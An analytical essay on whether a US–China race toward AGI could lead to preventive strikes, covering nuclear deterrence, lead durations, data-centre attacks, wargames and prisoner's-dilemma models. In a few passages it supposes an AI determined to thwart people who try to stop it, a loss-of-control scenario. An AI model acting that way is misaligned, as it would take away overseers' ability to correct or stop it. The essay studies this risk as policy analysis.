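James Fearon, whose 1995 paper set out the bargaining model, discusses this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), a RAND collection. He expects AGI to improve firepower and targeting, and guesses that this would help defenders more than attackers, who have to cross open ground. But a state that could disable its enemy's sensors and communications while protecting its own might gain a large but brief advantage. He also thinks that if China had AGI first, it could use better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

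Even a moderate shift like this could be dangerous. In the bargaining model, Arvany goes to war over a single strait. If leaders in Washington or Beijing thought AGI would decide a war over Taiwan, they could have a motive to act early, even if both governments were certain that nuclear deterrence would hold.

### Whether nuclear retaliation would survive

The strongest claims about how much power AGI will bring depend on it overcoming nuclear weapons. North Korea has about 7 percent of the American population and a tiny economy, but Fearon thinks its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. By the same reasoning, a country that used AGI to multiply its wealth and army many times over still could not safely conquer a nuclear rival unless it could destroy the rival's weapons before they were used or stop them in flight.

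Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that AI might find every mobile missile launcher, or make the oceans "transparent" so that submarines could no longer hide. They suggest it might also design a defence that could intercept any missiles that survived an attack.

A disarming strike would have to hit silos, submarines, bombers, mobile launchers and hidden stores at almost the same moment. If it had 100 targets and a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, and failures were independent, the chance of destroying them all would be only about 37 percent. With a 99.9 percent chance against each target, it would be about 90 percent, which still leaves one chance in ten of nuclear retaliation. The attacker also could not be sure of these figures, because it cannot rehearse the attack on the real targets. Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the odds of so many untested steps.

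Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, reach a similar view in their *Foreign Affairs* article "The end of mutual assured destruction?". According to a summary by Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed them on the 80,000 Hours podcast, they think that AI may make first strikes more capable but that near-certainty would remain extremely hard to achieve, and that even a 95 percent effective strike would not change what is at stake. China was thought to have about 600 nuclear warheads in 2025. A strike that destroyed 95 percent of them would leave 30, enough to destroy many cities.

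They consider cyberattacks the most plausible way to prevent retaliation, because a bunker 700 metres underground still depends on networks to pass on orders. Fearon proposes isolating these networks much more thoroughly from outside ones. That may become harder if armed forces connect AI to nuclear command systems, a trend that the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes.

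The defending state could also make its weapons harder to target by building decoys, moving the weapons at random, or keeping more bombers in the air. The RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that AI may help the side that is hiding more than the side that is searching. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts his picture of AI as a "fog of war machine" with the fears of Hendrycks and his co-authors. Missile defence has the further weakness that nuclear weapons can be delivered without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. Fearon adds that a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities. He does not consider such measures safe, and if AGI weakened existing deterrents, the scramble to restore them would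 create new dangers.

Patell and Guest report that Coates, in a forthcoming study, also thinks a decisive strategic advantage is unlikely, even for the only country with powerful AI. The attacker would not have to prevent all retaliation, but it would have to make the expected damage less than disastrous, and that requires several demanding technical conditions to hold at once.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, disagrees with Fearon about the effect of a large lead in AI. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale argues that AI-assisted research could make it practical to develop and deploy what a disarming strike would need. Fearon's argument is weak here because a threatened state would still have to build most of his countermeasures, and it might not have time if its rival's weapons improved by decades in a year or two. Whether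 deterrence survives therefore depends partly on how fast the shift comes.

One objection is that people cannot predict what a superintelligence could do. Rendall and colleagues compare speculation about whether it could disarm a nuclear state to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon replies that if AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, the only sensible policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere. Racing to build it first would be foolish, he argues, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers. This is a good reason not to base policy on that assumption, but it does not show that the assumption is false. Rendall and his co-authors point out that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger.

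### The speed of the shift

The argument for a sudden shift rests on intelligence recursion, in which AI systems take over the research that improves AI. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times the human pace, which would equal the labour of a million researchers. They then assume an overall speed-up of only ten times, which would still fit a decade of progress into a year. The assumption is cautious because AI research also needs computing power for experiments, and more researchers cannot make a six-week training run finish any sooner.

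A recursion may also slow down by itself, because discoveries get harder to make as the easier ones run out. Suppose that AI does all the research, that doubling its ability doubles the research done per month, and that the first doubling takes a year. If each doubling needs one and a half times as much research as the one before, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. In theory, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into four years, though shortages of chips or electricity would stop the process long before then. If each doubling needs three times as much research as the one before, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, and progress keeps slowing. The two cases look alike in the first year, so an early burst of progress would not show which one applied.

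The laboratories' own figures suggest that AI is doing more of their research, but don't show how much harder the remaining discoveries will be. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its Claude models "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led. The same month, in *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

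An outside test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), was less encouraging. It gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to measure anything precisely, but they suggest that AI may speed up engineering well before it can replace a researcher's judgement.

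Even if the research did speed up tenfold, armies would not change at the same rate. Fearon points out that someone still has to turn an idea for a drone swarm into factories and production lines, and then into units that know how to use the drones. This involves thousands of decisions by people who disagree and know different things. He concludes that the largest military gains may go to whichever country can reorganise its arms industry, an ability that depends more on its government and society than on its AI. Weisiger adds that peer armies would destroy each other's equipment so fast that an army using AGI would depend on how quickly it could replace its losses.

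Others expect the change to reach the wider world quickly. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, more than half gave at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Cyberattacks could also arrive sooner than anything that has to be manufactured, since a state can copy software and use it at once. The first effects of AGI on relative power might therefore be hard to see and attribute, while tanks and submarines changed little.

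### How long a lead would last

Hendrycks and colleagues think the first country to complete an intelligence recursion might keep its advantage for years or even indefinitely. To see what this depends on, suppose the laggard is six months behind and each country's research becomes ten times faster once its own recursion begins. The table gives the leader's advantage in years of progress at today's pace.

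| Months after the leader's recursion begins | Laggard follows six months later | Same, but progress stops after ten years' worth | Laggard steals the leader's model in month 3 and matches its pace | Laggard steals it in month 3 but works at half the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 12 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.75 |
| 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 6.25 |

In the first case, the laggard is never more than six months behind, but while the recursion continues, those six months amount to five years of ordinary progress. To exploit the gap, the leader would therefore have to turn its models into usable weapons within months, before its rival had similar models. If progress reaches a ceiling, the laggard catches up completely.

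Theft would shorten the lead further, and Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. The last column shows the limit of this argument. A laggard with fewer chips could steal the best model and still fall behind again, because it could not run as many copies or experiments. In the very long run, Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would end any lead based on computing power. But a leader that had gained a decisive strategic advantage by then might be able to stop those developers.

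Patell and Guest think the United States has a chance of getting powerful AI well before anyone else, because it already has several advantages in development and a small lead might grow as capable models help build better ones. They add that a rival may expect an American advantage to be temporary. If China expected to catch up within a few years, or to gain some other strategic advantage, it would have less reason to take desperate risks in the meantime.

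American models led by a clear margin in September 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests. According to SiliconANGLE, the Chinese company Xiaomi put its MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 46.3 on the same index, just ahead of two other Chinese models, GLM-5.3 at 45 and Kimi K3 at 44. All three are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download and run them. The gap of about 12 points is hard to convert into months, but it could be short, since the leading American score rose from 53 to 58 in about three weeks of September. Public scores also leave out any models that companies in either country have not released.

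Reaching superintelligence a week before China would not by itself make the United States supreme. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, stresses that there is no single threshold and that power depends on the gap in capabilities. If Chinese models always remained nearly as good as American ones, China would be unlikely to lose its place as a great power.

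### How likely it is, and when

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it does arrive by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. In July 2026, the estimate on the public forecasting site Metaculus was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. In a chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, forecast that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027.

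Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The institute's panel had to predict when AI would be better than the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, including many that have nothing to do with weapons or AI research. AI could take over AI research long before it met that standard, and that earlier date may matter more to a rival government.

The forecasters also interpret recent progress differently. The research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimated in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that this length was doubling every four to four and a half months, or growing six- to eightfold each year. If that trend continued for two or three years, AI would be able to do months of work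 unaided. But METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could no longer measure the best models reliably, because the models could already complete work that takes people 16 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

These are forecasts of a technology, and none gives the probability that it will cause a large and lasting shift in power. AGI might arrive in 2030 and reach several countries within months, or arrive in 2045 and stay with one country for a decade. Someone who thinks AGI is almost certain can still think a decisive strategic advantage is improbable. The bargaining model suggests that a government's decision to attack depends on how likely that advantage is, rather than how likely AGI is.

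### Why belief is enough

A window can open even if none of the estimates is correct. If Chinese leaders were convinced that American AGI would disarm them, they would have the same motive to act whether or not Fearon is right. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even if a disarming strike is a technical fantasy, the fear that a rival is close to achieving one could motivate a preventive attack. Weisiger, who expects first-mover advantages to be small, likewise thinks that military AI will be destabilising only if leaders believe the larger claims.

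Fearon's argument gives potential targets some reason to worry. The attacker cannot test a disarming strike, so it should doubt that one would succeed. But the target cannot test it either, so it cannot be sure that the strike would fail. The same uncertainty could make a cautious leader both unwilling to attack and afraid of being attacked. Fearon thinks a premeditated first strike is unlikely for this reason, and he worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack.

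IAPS assumes that if the United States alone had superintelligence, Chinese leaders would expect either the Communist Party to lose power or China to stop being a great power. A Chinese leader who believed the larger claims about AGI might therefore accept a risk of nuclear war that would otherwise seem absurd.

However, governments may not believe until late that AGI will shift power this much. Superintelligence is still only theoretical, and Rendall and his co-authors expect many policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction. They think a government would be most likely to risk nuclear war if it had clear evidence that a rival's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. Disbelief may therefore keep the peace in the early years, then end suddenly when there is little time left to avoid a crisis.

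### What Washington and Beijing seem to believe

American leaders talk as if the stakes were enormous. Besides President Trump's remark about whoever wins AI, his administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" and has cited the risk of falling behind competitors as a reason not to regulate. In September 2026 Trump played down calls to slow AI development. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, used similar language in August when he wrote about the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

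American policy suggests that the government does not expect the first country to reach AGI to dominate the world. The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 percent of American GDP, according to Hendrycks and his co-authors, and the same share today would be more than $100 billion. By comparison, Patell and Guest cite Pentagon awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. Companies are spending far more than that themselves, but they hope to sell the result. The government has also repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, its main rival. The administration probably sees AI as an important industry and a useful weapon, and by "winning" mostly means selling more of it and keeping ahead.

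The evidence that China is racing to superintelligence is weaker still. Rendall and colleagues see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors probably believe it, while others, including technology companies that lobby against regulation, benefit from it. Some evidence points the other way, such as an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

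This evidence is hard to interpret because a government that planned to race, or that feared an American lead, would have good reasons not to say so, and outsiders mostly see what China does in public. Chinese officials may also judge the threat by what American companies do rather than by what the American government spends. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's achievement as a measure of American state power, according to a study that Patell and Guest quote. If Chinese leaders see OpenAI and Anthropic in the same way, they could think the American government is racing even if it is not. Rendall and his co-authors warn that China may then feel compelled to race as well, even if it is not racing now.

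## Who would be tempted to attack, and what would hold them back

A government that fears a rival's AGI still has to decide whether an attack would leave it better off. Burdette and Demelash argue that preventive attacks are most likely when a state expects a large shift in power to leave it vulnerable to a hostile rival, and thinks the benefits of using force to stop its decline outweigh the drawbacks. They say this judgement depends on four variables: the expected shift, how well each preventive option would work, what drawbacks each would have, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway.

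### The four variables

Burdette and Demelash consider an attack most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes the opposite case in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (2025). If AI spread slowly through economies and armed forces, governments that were behind would expect to have time to catch up and would be less inclined to attack.

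The benefit of an attack depends partly on who launches it, since a short delay to the leader helps a close rival far more than one that is years behind.

The risks of attacking include retaliation, lost trade and the anger of other governments. A government that plants faulty code in a rival's software risks much less than one that fires missiles at the rival's data centres, but the rival may be able to repair the damage within a few weeks.

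Burdette and Demelash use "inevitable conflict" to mean either a war or a rival that makes excessive demands once it is stronger. The second is the bad peace that Arvany feared in the bargaining model. A government that thinks it will have to fight eventually compares a war now with a war later. If it would lose 30 units of whatever it values in a war now and 60 in a war in ten years, it does better to fight now only if it thinks the later war is more than 50 percent likely.

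Burdette and Demelash write that leaders "might roll the iron dice" if they believed that AGI was about to put them permanently in the power of enemies bent on destroying them, that force could prevent this, and that the fighting would not grow into a general war. A government that gave each belief an independent 50% chance of being true would put the chance that all three were true at only one in eight.

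### Preserving a monopoly or preventing one

Burdette and Demelash analysed three scenarios for preventive action and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to use force to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

In the working paper, the second conclusion compares the likelihood of preventive *war* in the two situations. In the version that RAND published, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, it compares the likelihood of preventive *attacks*. A state can attack without starting a war, as Israel did when it bombed Osirak. Both versions describe only war as unlikely, so the published conclusion leaves open how likely a single air strike or act of sabotage is.

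The comparison is surprising at first, because the laggard seems to have more at stake. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose each government scores its prospects from 0 (a nuclear war) to 100 (it alone has AGI). Both give 80 to a world in which they are roughly level, and the laggard gives 50 to one in which only its rival has AGI. Suppose also that a strike that fails without starting a nuclear war leaves the attacker no worse off than if it had waited. The last column of the table gives the highest chance of nuclear war at which a strike would still be worthwhile.

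| Attacker | Score for waiting | Score if the strike works | Chance that it works | Highest acceptable chance of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggard, striking a concentrated programme | 50 | 80 | 50% | 23% |
| Laggard, striking a dispersed programme | 50 | 80 | 10% | 6% |
| Leader, with no special advantage in attack | 80 | 100 | 50% | 11% |
| Leader, with AGI that helps it attack | 80 | 100 | 90% | 18% |

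If the leader and the laggard each have an even chance of success, the laggard will accept about twice as much risk. The leader is the more likely attacker only if it can attack much more effectively or believes its rival is less able to retaliate. AGI might give it both advantages. The leader would also have seen what AGI can do, while a laggard trying to prevent a monopoly would have to act on a forecast. Schub's finding that preventive conflict is more likely between states that start far apart in power also suggests that the leader is the more likely attacker.

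The temptation to attack a rival before it catches up does not always lead to war. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had the atomic bomb, and its officials doubted that such a war would achieve its aim. A leader in AGI might have similar doubts, and its main rival would already have a nuclear arsenal.

Preserving a monopoly may also take more than one attack, because a laggard can rebuild and other countries can start their own programmes. If each strike carried a 5 percent chance of nuclear war, the combined chance over six strikes would be about 26 percent, well above the 18 percent that the leader in the table would accept. The leader might do better to stay ahead by improving its own systems, especially if its lead was growing.

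The laggards with the best reason to attack are probably those only a few months behind, because a short delay to the leader could put them in front. That would not be enough for a laggard with no hope of catching up. It would have to wreck the leader's programme or use the threat of an attack to obtain something else, such as limits on what the leader may do with AGI. Stealing the leader's model might serve it better than any attack.

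Some American analysts have openly discussed attacking China's programme. Jacob Stokes wrote in 2026 that in some circumstances the United States should consider extreme measures, including strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI system. He included strikes before China had developed AGI. He also wrote that American agencies would have to decide which facilities to hit and with which weapons, while weighing the risk of a general war.

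### Countries outside the race

Russia has little prospect of building the most advanced AI itself. IAPS suggests that it may therefore have more reason than China to sabotage other countries' projects. Russia also has far more nuclear warheads than China, so it may be less afraid of retaliation.

However, Russia would gain less from an attack than this implies. If it sabotaged only American projects, China might reach AGI first, and Russia would still depend on a stronger power. To avoid that, it would have to hold back both countries. Russia and China might also each hope that the other would take the risk of attacking the United States.

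Sabotage by a third state could also start a war between the United States and China. If American engineers discovered that someone had corrupted a training run, officials would probably suspect China first. They might mistake an untraceable Russian operation for a Chinese attempt to win the race.

### Why a government might hold back

The strongest restraint is the threat of nuclear retaliation, as long as AGI does not remove the ability to retaliate. A government that bombed data centres on the territory of a nuclear power could not be sure how its rival would respond. The rival might strike data centres in the attacker's country, and then the side with more of them would have more to lose. The rival might also mistake the raid for the start of a larger attack, particularly if the bombs cut communications its armed forces used.

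Attackers also have reason to doubt that their strikes would work. Suppose five companies could each reach AGI, and an attack has an 80 percent chance of stopping any one of them. If these chances are independent, the probability of stopping all five is only about 33 percent. The attacker would also need to know about every serious project, including secret ones. Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. They add that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so two governments may judge the same balance of power differently.

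Leaders would struggle to justify such a war. Rendall and his co-authors find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that appears harmless. A government that bombed a company's computers would have to explain why a product used by office workers and students was a mortal danger, and much of its evidence would probably be secret. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor despite its civilian status, but Iraq was much less able to retaliate than the United States or China would be.

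The last restraint is that leaders may doubt that AGI will arrive, or that it will matter so much. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) describes China's approach to AGI as mixed, messy and still developing. AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities, but it does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's, and perhaps never will. CNAS expects that a state would have to put AGI to use before gaining wealth, power or influence from it. A Chinese leader who agreed would expect to have time to respond, and would see little reason to attack as soon as an American company announced a breakthrough.

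A paper summarised in RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* predicts that uncertainty about AGI will make some leaders more anxious to act and discourage others from taking great risks while it is unclear how large or near the danger is. It also argues that the danger would continue after AGI arrived, because the state that had it might face challenges to its new dominance.

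Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Keeping policymakers ignorant of such an important technology sounds irresponsible, but if Burdette and Demelash are right, telling leaders that AGI could transform the balance of power may make them more willing to attack. Rendall and his co-authors note that leaders who dismiss superintelligence will also underestimate the danger of losing control of it. Advisers could reduce the problem by explaining both the shift in power and the risk of losing control, since a leader who doubts that anyone can control superintelligence has less reason to want a monopoly on it.

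### Data centres as targets in war

No government is known to have bombed a data centre to stop a rival from reaching AGI, but data centres have been attacked in war. Early in its 2022 invasion, Russia aimed a cruise missile at a Ukrainian government data centre. Ukraine moved state data to commercial data centres elsewhere in Europe, and its government kept working.

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, a data-centre consultancy, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud providers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

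AWS divides its computers in the Emirates among three "availability zones", built apart so that a fire or power cut in one leaves the others running. The drones put two of the three out of action. Amazon first said that "objects" had started a fire, and expected repairs to take at least a day. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that after Amazon confirmed the drone strikes late on 2 March, it warned that recovery would be "prolonged" because of the physical damage. The outage disrupted banking, payments, food delivery and ride-hailing. Amazon also warned that the region remained unpredictable, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*.

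The attack showed that drones can disable large data centres, and that backups designed for accidents may fail when an enemy hits several sites at once. It also showed that much of the damage falls on people with no connection to a military target. Fortune (2026) presented the strikes as evidence that the industry is vulnerable to conflict just as it expands quickly in the Middle East. Companies that plan to train advanced AI there face an added danger, because an enemy may expect a milder response to an attack in Bahrain than to one in Virginia.

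Iran's justification may matter as much as the damage. Iran chose the Bahrain site because it supported American forces, according to state media cited in Torre News' *Amazon's Bahrain data center targeted by Iran for support of U.S. military* (2026). The American military does use AWS, including to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but it did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations. As armed forces run more AI in commercial data centres, enemies can more easily call those data centres military targets, which would weaken one of the restraints described above.

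The strikes are much weaker evidence about preventive attacks. Like most past raids on nuclear programmes, they took place in a war already under way. Iran was trying to hurt an enemy and its partners, and the sites it hit provided ordinary cloud services. The strikes do not show whether bombing could stop a company from training a new model.

### When a nuclear risk might seem worth taking

Rendall and colleagues describe most of these restraints themselves, but do not think they would necessarily prevent an attack. They think a state might risk nuclear war rather than let its rival gain a decisive strategic advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. This would be especially likely if the state saw clear signs that the rival's AI was rapidly improving itself, in an "intelligence explosion".

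In the table above, the laggard facing a dispersed programme would accept only a 6 percent chance of nuclear war, because a world in which its rival had AGI still scored 50. If clear evidence of an intelligence explosion convinced the laggard that it would soon be at its rival's mercy, that score might fall to 10. It would then accept up to a 41 percent chance of nuclear war, even though its strike would be no more likely to succeed. A government that is frightened enough and sees no better option may therefore attack even if it doubts that the attack would work.

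The Cuban missile crisis is good evidence that a leader will risk nuclear war to prevent an unfavourable change, but weaker evidence that a leader will attack first. According to his aide Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy put the chance of war during the crisis at between one in three and even. Yet he chose a naval quarantine over bombing, and settled the crisis through a bargain in which the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles and the United States secretly agreed to remove its own from Turkey.

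An AI crisis might also be harder to end than the Cuban Missile Crisis. In 1962 the United States photographed the Soviet missiles from the air and later watched the Soviet Union remove them. A government that demanded an end to a rival's intelligence explosion would struggle to check that the rival had complied, because the rival could keep copies of its models and continue the work at another site. A quarantine would not help much either, because neither country would need to ship its models across an ocean.

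The laggard also might not see an intelligence explosion in time. Companies may publish signs of one, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do when they report how much of their research AI performs. But outsiders cannot easily check these figures, and a government that wanted to avoid an attack would have reason to restrict their publication once they became alarming. Some of the evidence would then come from spies, and leaders would have to decide within weeks or months how far to trust it.

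A government might also want to attack if it feared that its rival would lose control of its AI. Rendall and his co-authors argue that people could stop an AI determined to thwart them only before it became superintelligent. A leader who accepted this might want to stop a rival's project whatever the effect on the balance of power. Assurances of the rival's peaceful intentions would not help much, because the leader would be worried about its competence.

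Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the two assumptions behind the American case for racing also make the race dangerous. The first is that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and the second is that states act rationally to secure their own survival. If both are true, a rival has strong reasons to resist by force, so the race makes a great-power war more likely. The race would be safer if only the United States believed that superintelligence would be decisive, but an American government would find it hard to justify an enormous programme at home without making the same case to Beijing.

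### What exercises can show

No government has faced this choice, so researchers have studied it through role-play. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one set of RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, which used a scenario called Two Moonshots. Each exercise presents participants with an acute crisis for American national or economic security that is also a sign of where AI is heading. A facilitator plays the president's national security adviser and leads a discussion of what the crisis means and how to prepare. How seriously the players took destabilising options depended on whether they believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a large advantage.

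This fits Burdette and Demelash's emphasis on beliefs. Such exercises can show which assumptions a decision depends on and which options people think of under pressure, but not how likely an attack is, because the organisers create the crisis and nobody dies if the players choose badly. The RAND exercises also concern American policy, so they are a poor guide to what Chinese leaders would do.

Researchers can learn more about causes by running a game many times and changing one thing between runs. In one such experiment, 580 players in 115 teams handled crises between two comparable nuclear powers. The designers varied only whether a team's nuclear command systems had cyber vulnerabilities and whether it could break into the other side's. Players who feared for their own systems did not rush to use nuclear weapons. The greater danger came from players who trusted their own cyberweapons too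 much and planned more aggressive attacks on the other side's nuclear forces. If leaders behave similarly, a confident state with AGI may be more dangerous than a frightened rival that is behind, which gives some support to Burdette and Demelash's conclusion about monopolies.

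## Racing and export controls as responses short of force

The players in these exercises faced a crisis that had already begun. A government that sees a rival's AGI coming some years ahead can take the less drastic step of speeding up its own work. Katzke and Futerman argue that in an arms race a state tries to keep pace with its rival, and may try to disrupt the rival's programme if it cannot. Several historical cases follow that order. Germany enlarged its army in 1912 and 1913 before going to war in 1914. The United States rearmed in response to the Soviet bomb, and ordered new bombers and missiles in response to the supposed window of vulnerability, but did not attack in either case.

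The bargaining model helps explain why states try racing first. In the case with a large shift and a cheap war, Arvany attacks because war is worth 1.45 to it and the best peace only 1.35. Suppose Arvany could instead spend 0.1 on its own shipyards. After that expense, the best peace is worth 1.85 if the shipyards keep its chance of winning at 0.8, and 1.25 if Belmor builds faster and overtakes it anyway. Arvany therefore does better to race than to attack if it thinks racing has more than a one-in-three chance of preserving the balance. It may also be able to attack later if it sees that it is losing the race, whereas it could not undo a war, so war becomes the better choice when racing looks close to hopeless.

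### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the race as a game in which two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risks. Exactly one country will develop AGI. This first mover gets a payoff of A, and the other country gets B from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost c, which represents the dangers of uncontrolled AGI, misuse and war.

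When the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to its expected payoff but brings on the shared cost, so accelerating pays if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If the rival accelerates, both countries bear c regardless of what the first country does, so the first loses nothing more by accelerating too. If the inequality holds, accelerating is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does. Both countries then accelerate, although both would be better off if neither did, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If c is too large for the inequality to hold, each country does best to match the other, as in a coordination game.

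The table shows both situations with invented numbers. A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, so a country gains 12 by accelerating alone, not counting the shared cost.

| What the countries do | Payoff if the shared cost is 5 | Payoff if the shared cost is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 70 | 70 |
| Only this country accelerates | 77 | 62 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 53 | 38 |
| Both accelerate | 65 | 50 |

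With a shared cost of 5, each country accelerates and ends up with 65 instead of 70. With a cost of 20, a country will go slowly if it thinks its rival is at least 60 percent likely to do the same.

Small disagreements about risk can decide which game the two countries are playing. If each would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, a government that thinks racing raises the probability of one by 1 percentage point expects each country to lose 10, and it accelerates. A government that thinks racing raises it by 2 points expects each to lose 20 and would prefer mutual restraint, but no one can measure such probabilities to within a percentage point.

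None of the quantities in the inequality is the value of AI to an army today. Present benefits matter only in a second version of the model, in which the countries choose a pace and keep to it through many rounds, until AGI arrives. In each round there is a probability p that it does not arrive, and the countries then collect interim returns, such as income from ordinary AI products. If C is the return to each country when both go slowly, and F is the return to a country that accelerates alone, mutual restraint is stable when

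((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

With a shared cost of 5, the middle term is 7. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, going slowly must bring in about 0.8 more per round than racing alone. At 50 percent, going slowly must bring in 7 more. Restraint therefore gets harder as AGI seems nearer. If current AI earned nothing for anyone, C and F would both be zero and the condition would be the same as in the single-round game.

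Countries can sustain restraint more easily if they respond to each other's behaviour. For example, they could agree to go slowly until one of them accelerates, and to race permanently after that. If AGI is distant enough, this works as long as both are better off in the meantime going slowly than racing. But each country has to be able to see that the other has accelerated.

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes a great deal. In it, both countries have the same information, estimate the risks alike and value coming first equally. One country's acceleration is enough to create the full danger, and companies do what governments decide. The model also leaves out any benefit from letting the other country go first. If the second country could copy the first one's work so cheaply that B was larger than A, neither would have reason to hurry.

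### Adding sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as able to hold each other back. In the simplest version of the model, a prisoner's dilemma played once, mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

Two governments can both choose sabotage, even though it lowers growth in both countries, if each cares enough about its lead over the other. In an example with invented numbers, each economy grows by 10 if neither country sabotages the other. If only one does, its economy grows by 9, because sabotage costs money, and its victim's grows by 4. If both do, each grows by 3. A government that cared only about its own growth would never choose sabotage, whatever its rival did. But if it valued each point of lead over its rival as much as half a point of growth,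 sabotaging alone would be worth 11.5 to it, and being the only victim 1.5. It would then do better to sabotage whatever its rival did, and if both governments had these preferences, each economy would grow by 3.

A one-shot game leads to mutual sabotage if governments care enough about relative power and each can hurt the other without losing much itself. Neither has to fear revenge because they play only once. Root's first models also leave out the dangers of AGI. When he adds cumulative risks of misuse, loss of control and the spread of AGI to others, cooperation becomes possible. He finds that "wonder weapons", repeated play and preemptive strikes all strengthen the incentives to compete.

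His finding about repeated play seems to conflict with that of Abraham and colleagues, who find that repetition can support restraint. But in their model, too, repetition helps little when the next round may well be the last, because a country that wins the race need not fear punishment afterwards. Restraint may therefore depend more on how soon the two governments expect a breakthrough than on whether they will deal with each other again. The MAIM proposal relies on the threat of sabotage to keep the peace, though the same threat makes cooperation fail in Root's first model.

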